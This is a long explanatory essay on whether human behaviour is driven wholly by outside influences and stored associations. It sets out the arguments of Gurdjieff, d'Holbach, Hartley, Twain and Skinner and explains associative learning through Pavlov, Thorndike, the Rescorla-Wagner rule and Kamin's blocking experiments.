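# Are people machines run by stored associations, and what would that mean for agency?

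## What the claim says, and four ideas it runs together

The idea that people are machines is an old one in philosophy and psychology. Its defenders hold that outside events, rather than the people themselves, start people's actions, and that what people do next depends on responses left by earlier experience. If they are right, it is unclear whether anyone acts for reasons, has goals of their own or deserves blame.

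G. I. Gurdjieff, a spiritual teacher active in Russia during the First World War, gave one of the bluntest versions of the claim. "Man is a machine," he told his pupil P. D. Ouspensky, who wrote down their talks in *In Search of the Miraculous*. Gurdjieff said that everything a person does, says, thinks and feels, including art and poetry, results from external influences, and that nobody can produce a single thought or action out of himself. He said it all happens the way rain falls when the temperature changes higher up. He added that everything goes the only way it can, that a machine is not responsible for its actions, and that a person who comes to know the machine can stop being one.

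That asserts several things at once, which an example can separate. Nora is reading at her desk when her phone buzzes, and she reaches for it. Someone who agrees with Gurdjieff will say that nothing else could have happened, that Nora is a working assembly of parts, and that the buzz moved her. Many who hold such views also explain why a buzz can move her: earlier buzzes came with messages, which left a stored link between the two. These are four different claims, though it is easy to argue for one and end up believing all of them. Philosophers call the claim that nothing else could have happened determinism, the claim about working parts mechanism, and the claim about stored links associationism. The claim that outside influences alone move us has no settled name, so we can call it the "automaton thesis".

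### Four theses

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism is true of the world if, given how things are at some time, the laws of nature fix how they go from then on. A determinist thinks that the state of the world in 1900, plus the laws, already entailed Nora's reach.

People often confuse determinism with fatalism or predictability. A fatalist thinks Nora would have reached no matter what anybody did, whereas a determinist can say she reached because of what she heard and wanted. Determinism also does not imply that anyone could have predicted her reach. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so the system can obey strict laws and still be impossible to forecast. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. The immediate causes are that the game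 is on, he is a bit thirsty, and he enjoyed doing this on other Saturdays. These look like his reasons for going rather than outside forces.

Mechanism, applied to people, is the view that behaviour comes from organised parts working according to causal laws. In the seventeenth century the word suggested clockwork, with bits of matter pushing one another by contact. Philosophers of science now require much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. The greenhouse effect meets this definition. A mechanist will say the same of whatever in Nora's ear, brain and arm makes her reach when she hears a sound.

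A mechanism need not be deterministic. The minimal definition deliberately omits regularity to include mechanisms that work irregularly or only once, and it allows for a part that fires by chance. Determinism without mechanism is a stranger possibility, but Leibniz's *Monadology* supplies most of an example. He thought that the world's basic substances, which he called monads, have no parts and cannot be changed internally by any other created thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that monads are immaterial and mind-like, and that the agreement between states of mind and states of body is pre-established. If a law allowed exactly one next state for each state of a monad, that monad would be deterministic, even though it has no parts and no other creature acts on it. Leibniz did call such substances "incorporeal automata", but he meant that they contain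 the source of their own activity, which is nearly the opposite of what Gurdjieff meant.

Associationism is the view that learning, thought and behaviour consist wholly or mainly of forming and firing associations. An association is a link, learned from past experience, through which one state tends to bring about another without inference. An associationist would say that Nora reached because buzzes and messages, or buzzes and reaching, have so often gone together in her life.

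Mechanism does not lead there, as a conventional chess program shows. The program is a mechanism if anything is. Yet it picks a move by working out which positions each legal move would lead to and scoring them, and it can do this for a position that neither it nor anyone else has met before. Its steps depend on the rules and on the form of what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* contrasts such computational steps with associative ones, which depend only on the links between one thought and another. (Some chess programs do learn from experience. The point is only that a mechanism need not.)

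Associationism does not imply determinism either. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect, the best-known law of associative learning: a response that leaves the animal satisfied becomes more likely when the same situation recurs. The response need not become certain. A learner's history might give it an 80 per cent chance of reaching when it hears a buzz, with a truly random event deciding each case. Associations would then run its whole life, but its future would still be open. An associationist can also reject mechanism. Thomas Brown, a Scottish philosopher of the early nineteenth century, traced all the supposed faculties of the mind to association, but he was a dualist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, he held that association is just the sequence of mental states, with no hidden link behind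 it.

The last idea is the automaton thesis, the claim that people are moved wholly by outside influences and originate nothing themselves. On this view, the buzz and Nora's history caused her to reach, and she originated no part of the action. Associationists can reject this thesis. Alexander Bain, a Victorian psychologist, made association the central principle of the intellect but counted a potential for spontaneous action among the inborn instincts. There is no contradiction in an organism that learns only by association but also begins movements that no stimulus prompted, which learning then shapes. David Hartley, who in 1749 tried to derive the whole of psychology from association and vibrations in the nerves, also saw no conflict between this mechanical picture and free will, properly understood. His case is weaker evidence than Bain's, since he may have been wrong about what his own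 theory allowed.

The automaton thesis could also be true if the others were false. Outside influences might have effects that depend on chance, and a creature with only inborn reflexes would be moved from outside without having learned any associations.

Determinism supports only a weak version of the automaton thesis. If determinism is true, conditions before Nora's life began were enough to bring about everything she will ever do. It follows that she "originates nothing" in the sense that she is never the first link in a causal chain. Gurdjieff meant something stronger. In Ouspensky's record, he says that people build houses and write books as it happens and not as they want to, and that they do not really desire anything. Determinism does not support this stronger claim. In a deterministic world, Nora's wish to read the message can be one of the causes of her reach, and if she had wished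 to be left alone, she might not have reached when she heard the same buzz.

### What an association is

For three centuries, the basic idea has been that some psychological states come together more easily than others, partly because they came together before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the simplest version to a footpath that gets a little firmer with each use. William James pointed out in 1890 that "association" can mean either a train of thoughts or the underlying link that produces it, and here it means the link.

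If someone associates salt with pepper, the thought of salt brings on the thought of pepper directly, with no rule or reasoning in between. Reasoning is therefore the wrong way to remove the association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who would gain $50,000 by not associating salt with pepper, but who would still associate them. On the standard account, an association weakens when the person experiences one item without the other or, if the association links an item to a good or bad feeling, when they experience the item with the opposite feeling.

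Associations differ in what they join. A link between two stimuli would make the buzz bring a message to mind. A link between stimulus and response would make the buzz set off the movement of Nora's hand, without her needing to think of a message. A link between response and outcome would join reaching with its results, such as news or a moment's relief from work. James Mill described something similar in 1829, when he wrote that motives are associations between actions and the pleasant or unpleasant sensations they produce.

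Behaviour alone does not always show which link produced it. Ivan Pavlov paired a bell with meat powder until the bell by itself made his dogs salivate. The dogs might have linked the bell to the meat, or the bell to salivating. Similarly, Thorndike's cats learned to lift a lever that opened the door of their box. The opening door plainly mattered to the learning, but it may have mattered only by strengthening a link between the box and the lifting, in which case the cats need not have stored anything about doors. The difference matters in practice, because if Nora has only a link from buzz to reach, she may keep reaching even when she has no interest in any message.

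The word also covers four kinds of theory, and it is possible to hold one without the rest:

- As a theory of learning, associationism is about how Nora came to respond as she does: repeated pairings in her past did it.
- As a theory of mental structure, it is about what the pairings left in her. She has a bare link, buzz/message, and no stored statement that a buzz means a message.
- As a theory of the passage from thought to thought, it is about what comes next. The buzz makes her think of her sister, then of trains, then of a holiday in Wales, and none of these thoughts is a reason for the one after it.
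- As a theory of the brain's wiring, it is about what carries all this out, namely a network of simple units with connections of different strengths.

Any one of these ideas can be true without the others. A child whose father always makes dinner when he gets home may learn from the pairings that if daddy is home, dinner will come soon. The child learns this by association, but the result is a conditional belief, which is more than an association. Conversely, someone can draw the same logical inference so often that the premises start to call up the conclusion by themselves. An associative network can also run a classical, rule-following program, so even a complete map of the connections in Nora's brain might leave it open whether her thinking is associative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls someone who accepts all four theories a pure associationist and adds that perhaps nobody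 ever was one. The claim that people are run by stored associations requires something close to pure associationism, so evidence that the brain is a network, or that people learn from pairings, is far from enough to establish it.

### Agency, reasons and freedom

Agency here means the capacity to act for goals or reasons, as distinct from merely being moved. Philosophers usually mean something like this, rather than the loose sense in which anything that causes a change is an agent, as when acid acts on metal. When the phone buzzes, Nora's shoulders may jump, which is something that happens to her. Reaching for the phone seems to be something she does, and a theory of agency has to explain the difference.

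The standard account goes back to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, they explained action in terms of intentional action, and held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. A person acts for a reason when a goal, together with a belief about how to reach it, makes sense of the action from that person's point of view. Nora wants to know whether her sister's train has arrived, and she takes the buzz to be her sister's message, so she reaches. If she accidentally knocks over a mug on the way, that is also something she did, because the same movement was intentional under another description.

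Davidson added that the goal and the belief must cause the movement, and in the right way. This account is compatible with mechanism and determinism, since it requires causes itself. Some philosophers think it leaves out the agent's power to initiate action, which they say can't be explained as desires causing movements and which an agent may use for no reason at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the idea that agents initiate action to Aristotle, who described behaviour as self-movement with its source in the agent. The automaton thesis denies that people have any such source in them. Followers of Davidson can answer that Nora initiates the reach when her own desires and intentions cause it, and that initiating an action involves nothing more. How much of our agency we would lose if the automaton thesis were true therefore depends partly on who is right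 about initiation.

Free will is the kind of control over one's actions that most philosophers think moral responsibility requires. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two worries behind incompatibilism. The first is that if only one future is possible, Nora could not have left the phone where it was. The second concerns the source of the action. Choosing to pick up a cup of coffee seems to originate in the person in a way that a heartbeat does not, but if events before Nora's birth were enough to make her reach for the phone, she is not the ultimate source of that action. Some compatibilists reply that she could have done otherwise in the sense that matters for responsibility, others that responsibility never required this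 ability, and most deny that anyone has to be an ultimate source.

Both positions concern what determinism would mean, not whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) distinguishes determinism, a claim about the laws of nature, from incompatibilism, a claim about how determinism bears on free will. An incompatibilist can reject determinism and believe that people are free. So when Gurdjieff moves from "machine" to "not responsible", he relies on a further premise that needs its own defence.

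Compatibilism would not settle the matter for or against him either. A compatibilist could agree that having a deterministic brain doesn't make Nora unfree, and still hold that she would not be acting for reasons if bare links from cue to movement ran everything she did. The problem would then be the kind of mechanism she was, and adding randomness to it would not help.

Two questions remain, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the description is true of people, so that stored associations and outside influences together account for what Nora does. The second is whether, if the description were true, she would still have reasons and goals and could still be held responsible for picking up the phone.

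## The case that people are moved wholly from outside

Between 1749 and 1971, several writers with little else in common defended something close to the automaton thesis, including a devout English physician, an atheist baron, an American humorist, a behavioural psychologist and Gurdjieff. Their reasoning is similar enough to present as one argument.

Mark Twain gave the shortest version in *What Is Man?*, a dialogue that he printed privately and without his name in 1906. An Old Man tells a Young Man that people are what their make, their heredity, their surroundings and their company have made them. Outside influences alone move a man, he says, and he "originates nothing, not even a thought". With the steps filled in, the argument runs:

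1. What a person does at any moment follows from the stimuli acting on them and from their make-up at that moment.
2. Their make-up follows from heredity and from the stimuli that acted on them earlier.
3. They chose neither their heredity nor those earlier stimuli.
4. So nothing they do originates in them.

Nora reaches because of both the buzz and the state she is in this afternoon. That state is the product of her genes, her parents, her sister and thousands of earlier buzzes. She chose none of these, so the reach does not begin with her.

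"Make-up" here means everything about a person that affects how they respond, including temperament, memories, beliefs and wants. On this argument, Nora's desire to read the message can therefore help to move her hand. The argument does not depend on T. H. Huxley's later view that conscious states are by-products that cause nothing.

### Why the defenders believed the premises

The physician David Hartley argued in *Observations on Man* (1749) that, given the circumstances of their body and mind, a person cannot equally well do an action or its opposite. He called this the mechanism of the human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* describes how he applied it to the will. A baby at first closes its fingers on anything that touches its palm. Later the sight of a toy sets off the same grasp, then the words "take hold", then the sight of the nurse's hand, until a state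 of mind forms that Hartley was willing to call the will to grasp. On this account, the will forms through experience, as any other habit of mind does.

Hartley also had an explanation for why a toddler who can walk sometimes refuses when asked, even though nothing seems to have changed. Adults attribute this to the child's will. Hartley thought careful observation would always reveal some difference in the circumstances. He had three children of his own to watch, but he could not have observed nearly enough to support a claim about every case.

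Baron d'Holbach, in *The System of Nature* (1770), examined the cases that look most like free choice. A very thirsty man finds a fountain and wants to drink, but stops when someone tells him the water is poisoned. D'Holbach says that the wish to stay alive moved him both times, and that the news about the poison only changed what it moved him to do. If the man drinks anyway, his thirst was the stronger motive. On this view, a person deliberates while two motives alternate and neither is yet strong enough to make him act. When an opponent offers to prove his freedom by choosing whether to move his hand, d'Holbach replies that the wish to win the argument determines what he does.

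D'Holbach's best reply is about self-control. He denies that people can check a desire at will by thinking of the harm it would bring them, though they seem able to. Ideas come to mind through associations with other ideas, which the person did not arrange. When someone is in the grip of a passion, the thought that would have stopped them comes too late or not at all. Suppose Nora leaves the phone alone because she remembers promising herself an hour's reading. D'Holbach would ask what reminded her, and she would probably have to admit that it just came to her. Twain's Old Man makes the same point with insomnia, when people lie awake telling themselves to stop thinking but keep thinking anyway.

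D'Holbach also explains why people feel free even though, on his view, they are not. He argues that so many causes act on them, in such complicated ways, that they cannot trace the causes. Someone who always had to walk west, by contrast, would soon notice the compulsion. This explanation would account for the feeling of freedom if people were moved wholly from outside, but it is not evidence that they are.

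The examples also illustrate the view better than they test it. Whatever the thirsty man does, d'Holbach says that the stronger motive won, and he offers no way to measure a motive's strength except by seeing whether it wins. Twain has the same problem with his example of a man who gives his last quarter to a starving old woman on a freezing night and then walks three miles home through the snow. The Young Man sees this as self-sacrifice, but the Old Man says that the giver did it for his own peace of mind. It is hard to think of any act that the Old Man could not explain this way.

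In *The Psychology of Man's Possible Evolution*, Ouspensky reports with approval a falsifiable nineteenth-century opinion that a living person deprived of all impressions from birth would never make the smallest movement. He compares memory to a set of phonograph rolls on which impressions leave marks. Associations connect marks that arrived together or resemble one another, and he says people can think only what is already on the rolls.

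A 1911 experiment is evidence against the claim about movement. The physiologist Thomas Graham Brown found that a cat's spinal cord could produce the alternating muscle contractions of walking even after he had cut it off from the brain and from sensation in the leg. Ouspensky could answer that the opinion he reports covers inner impressions as well as outer ones, and that a living body always supplies some inner ones. But then the influences that move people would include events in their own bodies, and he would be giving up the claim that everything comes from outside.

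In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), the psychologist B. F. Skinner recalled the old idea that a falling body speeds up because it grows more jubilant as it gets nearer home. Physicists dropped that idea, and he thought psychologists should likewise drop "autonomous man", the inner person who supposedly decides what the outer one does. Skinner said we credit this inner person only with what we cannot yet explain. He wrote that the outside world selects among the things people do, rather than pushing or pulling them, since the past consequences of an action affect whether they repeat it.

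Skinner had better evidence than the others, because he could change what animals did by changing the consequences of their behaviour. But he worked mostly with rats and pigeons in small chambers, and he drew conclusions about whole societies. The history of science also supports his view less than he wanted. It suggests that behaviour has causes, but many of the causes scientists have found are events in people's brains rather than outside influences.

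It is an empirical question whether behaviour follows from stimuli and a person's make-up, and whether that make-up follows from heredity and earlier stimuli. Nobody has shown that either holds exactly for even one human life. Chance might play a part, but the thesis can allow for that.

The claim that people chose none of what shaped them is harder to assess. Nobody chose their genes or their infancy, but Nora did choose to move to the city, and living there has changed her. A defender of the claim will say that she chose the city because of her make-up at the time, and will trace that make-up back to a baby who had chosen nothing. So the claim holds for adults only if we count a chosen influence as unchosen whenever the causes of the choice go back to things the person didn't choose.

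The last step, to "nothing they do originates in them", is philosophical, because two people could agree about every cause of Nora's reach and still disagree about whether it originated in her.

### What they thought followed

Hartley accepted the premises without concluding that people are passive. He denied that anyone could act differently in exactly the same circumstances. But he thought that people really do deliberate, choose and resist temptation, and that the mechanism makes this possible. He distinguished a popular language of choices and resolutions from a philosophical language of causes, and held that we run into insurmountable difficulties only when we mix the two.

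Samuel Taylor Coleridge, rather than Hartley himself, drew the automaton thesis from Hartley's theory. Coleridge had admired Hartley enough to name a son after him, but he later objected that, if Hartley were right, our lives would be divided between the despotism of outward impressions and a passive memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coleridge reached this conclusion by attributing to Hartley a law he never stated, that ideas become associated only by occurring close together. Hartley regarded automatic skills as achievements. A pianist who no longer has to think about her fingers can improvise.

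Joseph Priestley, the chemist and Unitarian minister, said that he owed more to Hartley's book than to any other except the Bible. In *The Doctrine of Philosophical Necessity Illustrated* (1777), he argued that morality depends on necessity, because praise, blame and teaching work by giving people motives and would have no effect on a will that no motive could determine. Both men believed that God was the ultimate source of the whole chain of causes, and Hartley expected it to bring everyone to happiness in the end.

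D'Holbach, who wanted reform without God, called education the agriculture of the mind. He thought good upbringing and fair laws would make most people virtuous as reliably as good farming produces grain. He has a miser defend himself by asking why he should renounce money when everyone around him praises it and nobody asks how the rich came by it. D'Holbach complains that such societies punish the poor for excesses they respect in the powerful. Twain's Old Man, who is gentler, advises people to train their ideals upwards until what pleases them most also benefits their neighbours.

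Skinner argued that talk of freedom and dignity hindered the deliberate design of environments in which people behave well without punishment. As long as people credit the inner person for good behaviour and blame it for bad, he thought, they will keep punishing and will resist such design.

Gurdjieff had no such programme. He told Ouspensky that wars happen when two or three planets pass too near each other and the tension makes people on earth start killing. The only evidence he gave was that people tense up when a stranger passes close by on a narrow pavement. His remedy was for a few individuals, who could stop being machines through long work on themselves.

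Gurdjieff's complaint about everyone else was also rather different from d'Holbach's. When a man promises to keep a secret, Gurdjieff said, only one of the many people in him promises, and tomorrow another will tell his wife. In a later talk, reproduced in an online collection of passages headed *mechanicalness*, he says that each shock from outside calls up a different "I", and that a man has nothing permanent in him that could exercise control. This criticism would not apply to someone with settled purposes, wherever those purposes came from, whereas the numbered argument applies to everybody.

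Julien Offray de La Mettrie was a mechanist who rejected the idea that only outside forces set people going, though he is often grouped with these writers because of the title of his 1747 book, *L'Homme machine* ("Man a Machine"). He described the human body as a machine that winds its own springs. He pointed to hearts that keep beating and muscles that contract after removal from the body, and concluded that living matter has its own principle of motion. He knew that the machine needs food, but food supplies only the energy, while the body's organisation mostly determines how it is used. Kant thought that being moved by inner springs was still not real freedom, since a turnspit also moves by itself once somebody has wound it.

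D'Holbach's comparison with gunpowder supports La Mettrie's view better than it supports his own. He says gunpowder has an activity of its own but never shows it until someone applies fire. That is true, but the same flame would not make sand explode, so the powder's makeup explains most of the explosion.

### Does "it all came from outside" mean that the person does nothing?

The matter that makes up Nora's stomach came from outside her, and so did the genes that shaped it, yet her stomach digests her lunch. This shows that a thing can do something even though all its ingredients came from elsewhere. It does not show that Nora acts, because digesting is not acting for a reason. To reach their conclusion, the defenders still need the further premise that whatever has its sufficient causes outside a person cannot originate in that person.

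If we accept that premise, it applies to other people as well as Nora. Her parents, who brought her up, and her sister, who sent the message, did not choose their genes or pasts either. If that means Nora does nothing, then they did nothing either, and it becomes hard to say what outside influences move her. Hartley could accept this result because he believed that God causes all things. Gurdjieff could accept it too, at least for everyone who is still a machine.

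The claim that people are moved wholly from outside is awkward for d'Holbach, who did not want a first mover. In an earlier chapter he insists that matter moves by its own energies and needs nothing outside to set it going, but he also says that no motion is strictly spontaneous and that some exterior cause secretly moves the will. These claims are compatible if he means that everything has its own way of acting, which other things set off. But then a person also has their own way of acting, and d'Holbach should not say later, in the chapter on free agency, that man is "purely passive in the motion he receives".

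In that chapter he also compares a man thrown out of a window with a man who jumps. The only difference he sees is that the impulse to jump comes from within the man, although its remoter cause is outside. That difference is important because the first man would have fallen even if he had wanted to live, while the second might have stayed in the room. What the second man wants affects what happens, and those wants are his. Someone may still doubt that he is free, or that we should blame him, but saying that outside forces moved both men alike describes the case poorly.

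D'Holbach also compares man to a swimmer whom the current carries along whatever he does with his arms. This image has the same fault, because in d'Holbach's own theory the strokes are among the causes of where the swimmer ends up. It fits fatalism rather than determinism, and d'Holbach himself assumes that effort makes a difference whenever he recommends better schools.

Twain's version is partly about novelty. His Old Man says that Shakespeare created nothing, because all his material came from outside. He compares most people to sewing machines and Shakespeare to a Gobelin loom, which weaves great tapestries. But nobody could find the tapestry in the threads, and a sewing machine with the same threads would not have produced it, so by his own comparison the loom contributes something. The Old Man is right that Shakespeare did not make himself a loom, but that is a different claim from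 saying that he created nothing.

One reply from defenders of the thesis is that only an uncaused cause really originates anything. Their conclusion then follows from the premises, but only in the weak sense that Nora is never the first cause of what she does, which does not support Gurdjieff's stronger claims.

They can also say that what goes on in Nora is too simple to count as deciding, because a cue just sets off a movement. That would be a much stronger case, but it needs evidence about how her make-up works. The numbered argument contains none, and its steps would be the same if her make-up consisted of careful plans.

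### Who starts the work, and who designs the environment?

D'Holbach has a good answer to the objection that it seems odd to urge people to reform society or themselves if everything merely happens. Books, laws and advice are causes too, and he says that even a good book, if it touched the heart of a great prince, might change the conduct of a whole people. An author can write in the hope of such an effect and still believe that his own decision to write had causes.

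Skinner can say the same about the people who are to design better environments, so his account does not require a designer outside the system. These people care about the results, and know how to achieve them, because of earlier practices in their culture. He also thought control runs both ways. In his example of a laboratory, the scientist's apparatus controls the pigeon, while the pigeon's behaviour controls what the scientist does next.

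Skinner wrote that a person does not act upon the world, but that the world acts upon the person. He also wrote that people have largely made the environment that controls them. Both statements can be true only if the first means that people never act without causes. If making an environment counts as something people do, then so do ordinary acts such as picking up a phone.

The designers must still choose which environment to aim for. Skinner's test was whether a culture's practices help it to survive, and he wanted the people in control to be subject to control in return. In a review published the same year, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that nothing in Skinner's principles would rule out a well-run concentration camp. Skinner could reply that the people who run a camp are not subject to control in return. But explaining what shaped the designers' preferences does not tell them whether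 to keep that requirement, and Skinner clearly thought they had good reason to keep it.

Gurdjieff's position is harder to make consistent. When Ouspensky asked him whether nothing at all could be done, he answered, "Absolutely nothing." Yet he charged pupils a thousand roubles a year for work on themselves, and told Ouspensky that this work consists in choosing which influence to fall under. If people are machines that cannot do anything, they presumably cannot choose an influence.

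In his later lectures Ouspensky explains how the work could begin without the machine starting it. Ordinary life exposes people to interests such as money, safety and fame, which he calls influence A. They also meet influence B, ideas that began in special schools and reach them, much diluted, through religion, philosophy and art. In some people the effects of influence B accumulate until they fuse into a "magnetic centre", a group of interests strong enough to steer them. If such a person happens to meet a school, the magnetic centre helps them to recognise it, and the direct teaching they receive there is influence C. He says they then become free from the law of accident in one part of themselves, though he admits that all this takes luck.

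This removes the contradiction, because outside influences begin the work. (Ouspensky gives no evidence that the schools exist, or that influence B comes from them.) But it creates a problem for the argument that people are machines. The pupil who completes the work did not choose to be born where influence B could reach him, or to have the temperament that responded to it. His new make-up came from heredity and past influences, just as his old one did. If that means nothing originates in him, nobody ever stops being a machine.

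If instead the finished pupil really does things, then people can do things even though their make-up came from outside. Gurdjieff seems committed to this second option, since he said that a machine that comes to know itself begins to be responsible for its actions. A person would then differ from a machine in how they work now, so he could not show that the people in the street were machines by pointing out that everything in them came from outside.

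## How a machine of associations would produce behaviour

To show that the people in the street are machines, Gurdjieff needed to explain their behaviour by an internal process too simple to be called deciding. Associationists have worked on such an explanation for almost three centuries. They started with rules about which thought follows which and now have equations that can control a robot.

### From ideas to movements

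The Scottish philosopher David Hume was arguably the first to try to explain thinking in general by association, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thought association was how ideas ordinarily follow one another, whereas John Locke, who coined the phrase "association of ideas", had treated it as a failure of reasoning. Hume held that simple ideas are copies of sense impressions, and that one idea brings on another through resemblance, nearness in time or place, or cause and effect. A photograph makes Nora think of her sister because it looks like her sister. Her desk makes her think of the lamp on it, and a slipping knife makes her think of a cut.

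These principles can explain some odd remarks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Hobbes's story of a conversation about the English Civil War in which somebody suddenly asked what a Roman penny was worth. Hobbes reasoned that the thought of the war led to the handing over of the king, then to the handing over of Christ, and then to the thirty pence paid for it. But he worked this out afterwards, and the story doesn't explain why the speaker's thoughts took this path when the war has many other associations. Thomas Brown later listed nine secondary laws to help explain why one idea comes to mind rather than another, covering factors such as how recently and how often two ideas had occurred together.

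The associations described so far only link thoughts to one another. Pavlov's conditioning experiments added links to bodily responses, by training dogs to salivate at a bell that had been paired with meat powder. Psychologists call the meat powder an unconditioned stimulus, because it causes salivation without training, and the bell a conditioned one. Rats link sickness with flavours much more readily than with lights or sounds, so Pavlov was wrong to think that any sight, sound or smell would work as well as a bell. When the bell no longer brings food, the dog stops salivating at it, which psychologists call extinction. The response sometimes comes back later, so the old link may survive extinction while a newer one suppresses it.

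Pavlov's dogs learned new triggers for a response they already had. Thorndike's cats learned a new action, lifting a lever, because it let them out, as his law of effect predicts. He also proposed a law of exercise, which says that the more often a response and a situation have gone together, the more strongly they become linked. For Skinner, behaviour in a given situation depends on how often and how strongly a consequence has reinforced it there.

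Under these rules, Nora can reach for the phone without deciding to. She once picked up a buzzing phone, perhaps because she was curious or somebody told her to, and found a message she liked. This strengthened the link between the buzz and reaching. After several hundred repetitions, she reaches because the buzz is linked more strongly to reaching than to anything else she might do.

Engineers soon built machines that learn this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in 1948. It would begin with random choices, make a choice permanent after a pleasure signal and cancel it after a pain signal. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, who consulted Skinner closely, built a machine with 40 artificial synapses that simulated rats running through a maze. Each synapse passed on a signal with a certain probability. When a simulated rat reached its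 goal, an operator gave a reward, and the machine strengthened the connections that had just been active. Minsky's machine is good evidence that trial and error needs no inner person to direct it, but it doesn't show whether real rats or people learn in the same way.

### How much a link changes

The law of effect gives the direction in which a link changes, but not the amount. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for the amount, and Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call theirs the most influential theory of associative learning. They set it out as follows:

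ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which is greater for a bigger shock or meal. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on that trial. α and β set the speed of learning and lie between 0 and 1. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome.

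Suppose a bell is the only cue, αβ is 0.3 and λ is 1. Before training, V is 0. The first pairing with food adds 0.3 × (1 − 0), so V becomes 0.30. The second adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, raising V to 0.51. The third adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.147, raising it to 0.657. Each trial closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap between V and λ, so learning is quick at first and then slows. If the food then stops, λ is 0 and the same rule reduces V to 0.46 after one trial and 0.32 after two.

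The difference λ − ΣV is a prediction error, the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome the animal expected from all the cues together. Earlier theorists had compared λ with the strength of each cue separately. Adding the cues together explains a result that had puzzled people who thought pairing a cue with an outcome was enough for learning.

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, reported the result in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967). He trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. Now and then he presented a three-minute signal that ended with a brief shock, and the rats came to press less during the signal because they were afraid. He measured their fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means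 the rat stopped pressing during the signal. The signal was a noise, a light or both. Some rats had learned that the noise meant shock before he added the light, and at the end he tested them with the light alone.

| Training with noise alone | Training with noise and light | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 trials, weak shock | .05 |
| 16 trials, weak shock | 8 trials, weak shock | .45 |
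| 24 trials, weak shock | None | .44 |
| 16 trials, weak shock | 8 trials, strong shock | .14 |
| 8 trials, strong shock | 8 trials, strong shock | .36 |

The rats in the first two rows had the same eight pairings of light and shock. Those without earlier training became very afraid of the light, while those that already feared the noise feared the light hardly more than rats that first saw it in the test. Kamin called this blocking and proposed that an animal learns about an outcome only when the outcome surprises it. The last two rows support his proposal, since a strong shock undid most of the blocking when it was new but not when the rats had learned to expect it from the noise.

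The Rescorla-Wagner rule makes this idea exact. With a learning rate (αβ) of 0.3 and a maximum associative strength (λ) of 1, sixteen trials bring the noise's strength to 0.997. When the light is then added, only 0.003 is left to gain, so the light gains almost nothing however many trials follow. Without the earlier training, the light and noise share the available strength and end up with about 0.5 each. If a stronger shock raises λ from 1 to 2 when the light is added, about 1 is left to gain, and the light gains 0.3 on the first trial.

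Kamin's blocked rats had learned a little about the light. When he later paired the light alone with shock, they came to fear it faster than rats that had only heard the noise, with median ratios of .28 and .38. Rats that had met the noise and light together once did as well as rats that had met them together eight times, so the learning must have happened on the first of those trials. Kamin also found that adding the light made the rats slightly less afraid on that trial, before the shock came. The rule does not explain this drop in fear, because a new cue has no strength and should not change the total.

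### When pairing is not enough

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS in Fear*, showed that pairing a tone with shocks is not enough to make rats fear the tone. Some rats got shocks at random, whether or not the tone was sounding. Others got shocks only during the tone. Both groups got the same average number of shocks during the tone, but only the second group came to fear it.

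He then varied the chance of a shock with and without the tone across eighty rats. When the two chances were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone, even if it had often come with shocks. When they were unequal, fear grew with the chance of a shock during the tone and shrank with the chance of a shock at other times. The rats with a 0.1 chance during the tone and no chance at other times had far fewer shocks with the tone than the rats with a 0.4 chance at all times, but they feared the tone much more.

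The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain the rats' behaviour more simply than the idea that they estimate the chance of a shock with and without the tone and compare the two. The explanation counts the box itself as a cue. Suppose the chance of a shock is 0.4 whether or not the tone sounds. The box is always present, so its strength settles at around 0.4 of the maximum. It then already accounts for the shocks when the tone sounds, so the tone gains no strength. If shocks come only during the tone, the box loses its strength during the long periods without the tone, and the tone ends up with the 0.4. In the long run, the tone's strength equals the difference between the two probabilities, provided learning is equally fast on trials with and without a shock. The rat doesn't have to calculate either probability, because adjusting the strengths after each trial gives the same result.

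Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe other cases in which simple adjustments may produce what looks like reasoning. Pigeons that learn which item in each neighbouring pair of a series brings food can then choose correctly between two items they have never seen together. People who do this seem to reason that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. One researcher found that a model based on the Rescorla-Wagner rule could account for all the published results of this kind. People also show blocking when they judge whether a food causes an allergy. This makes the associative account harder to dismiss, but it does not show that people use the rule, since someone who reasons well about causes may also give no credit to a second food when the first already explains the allergy.

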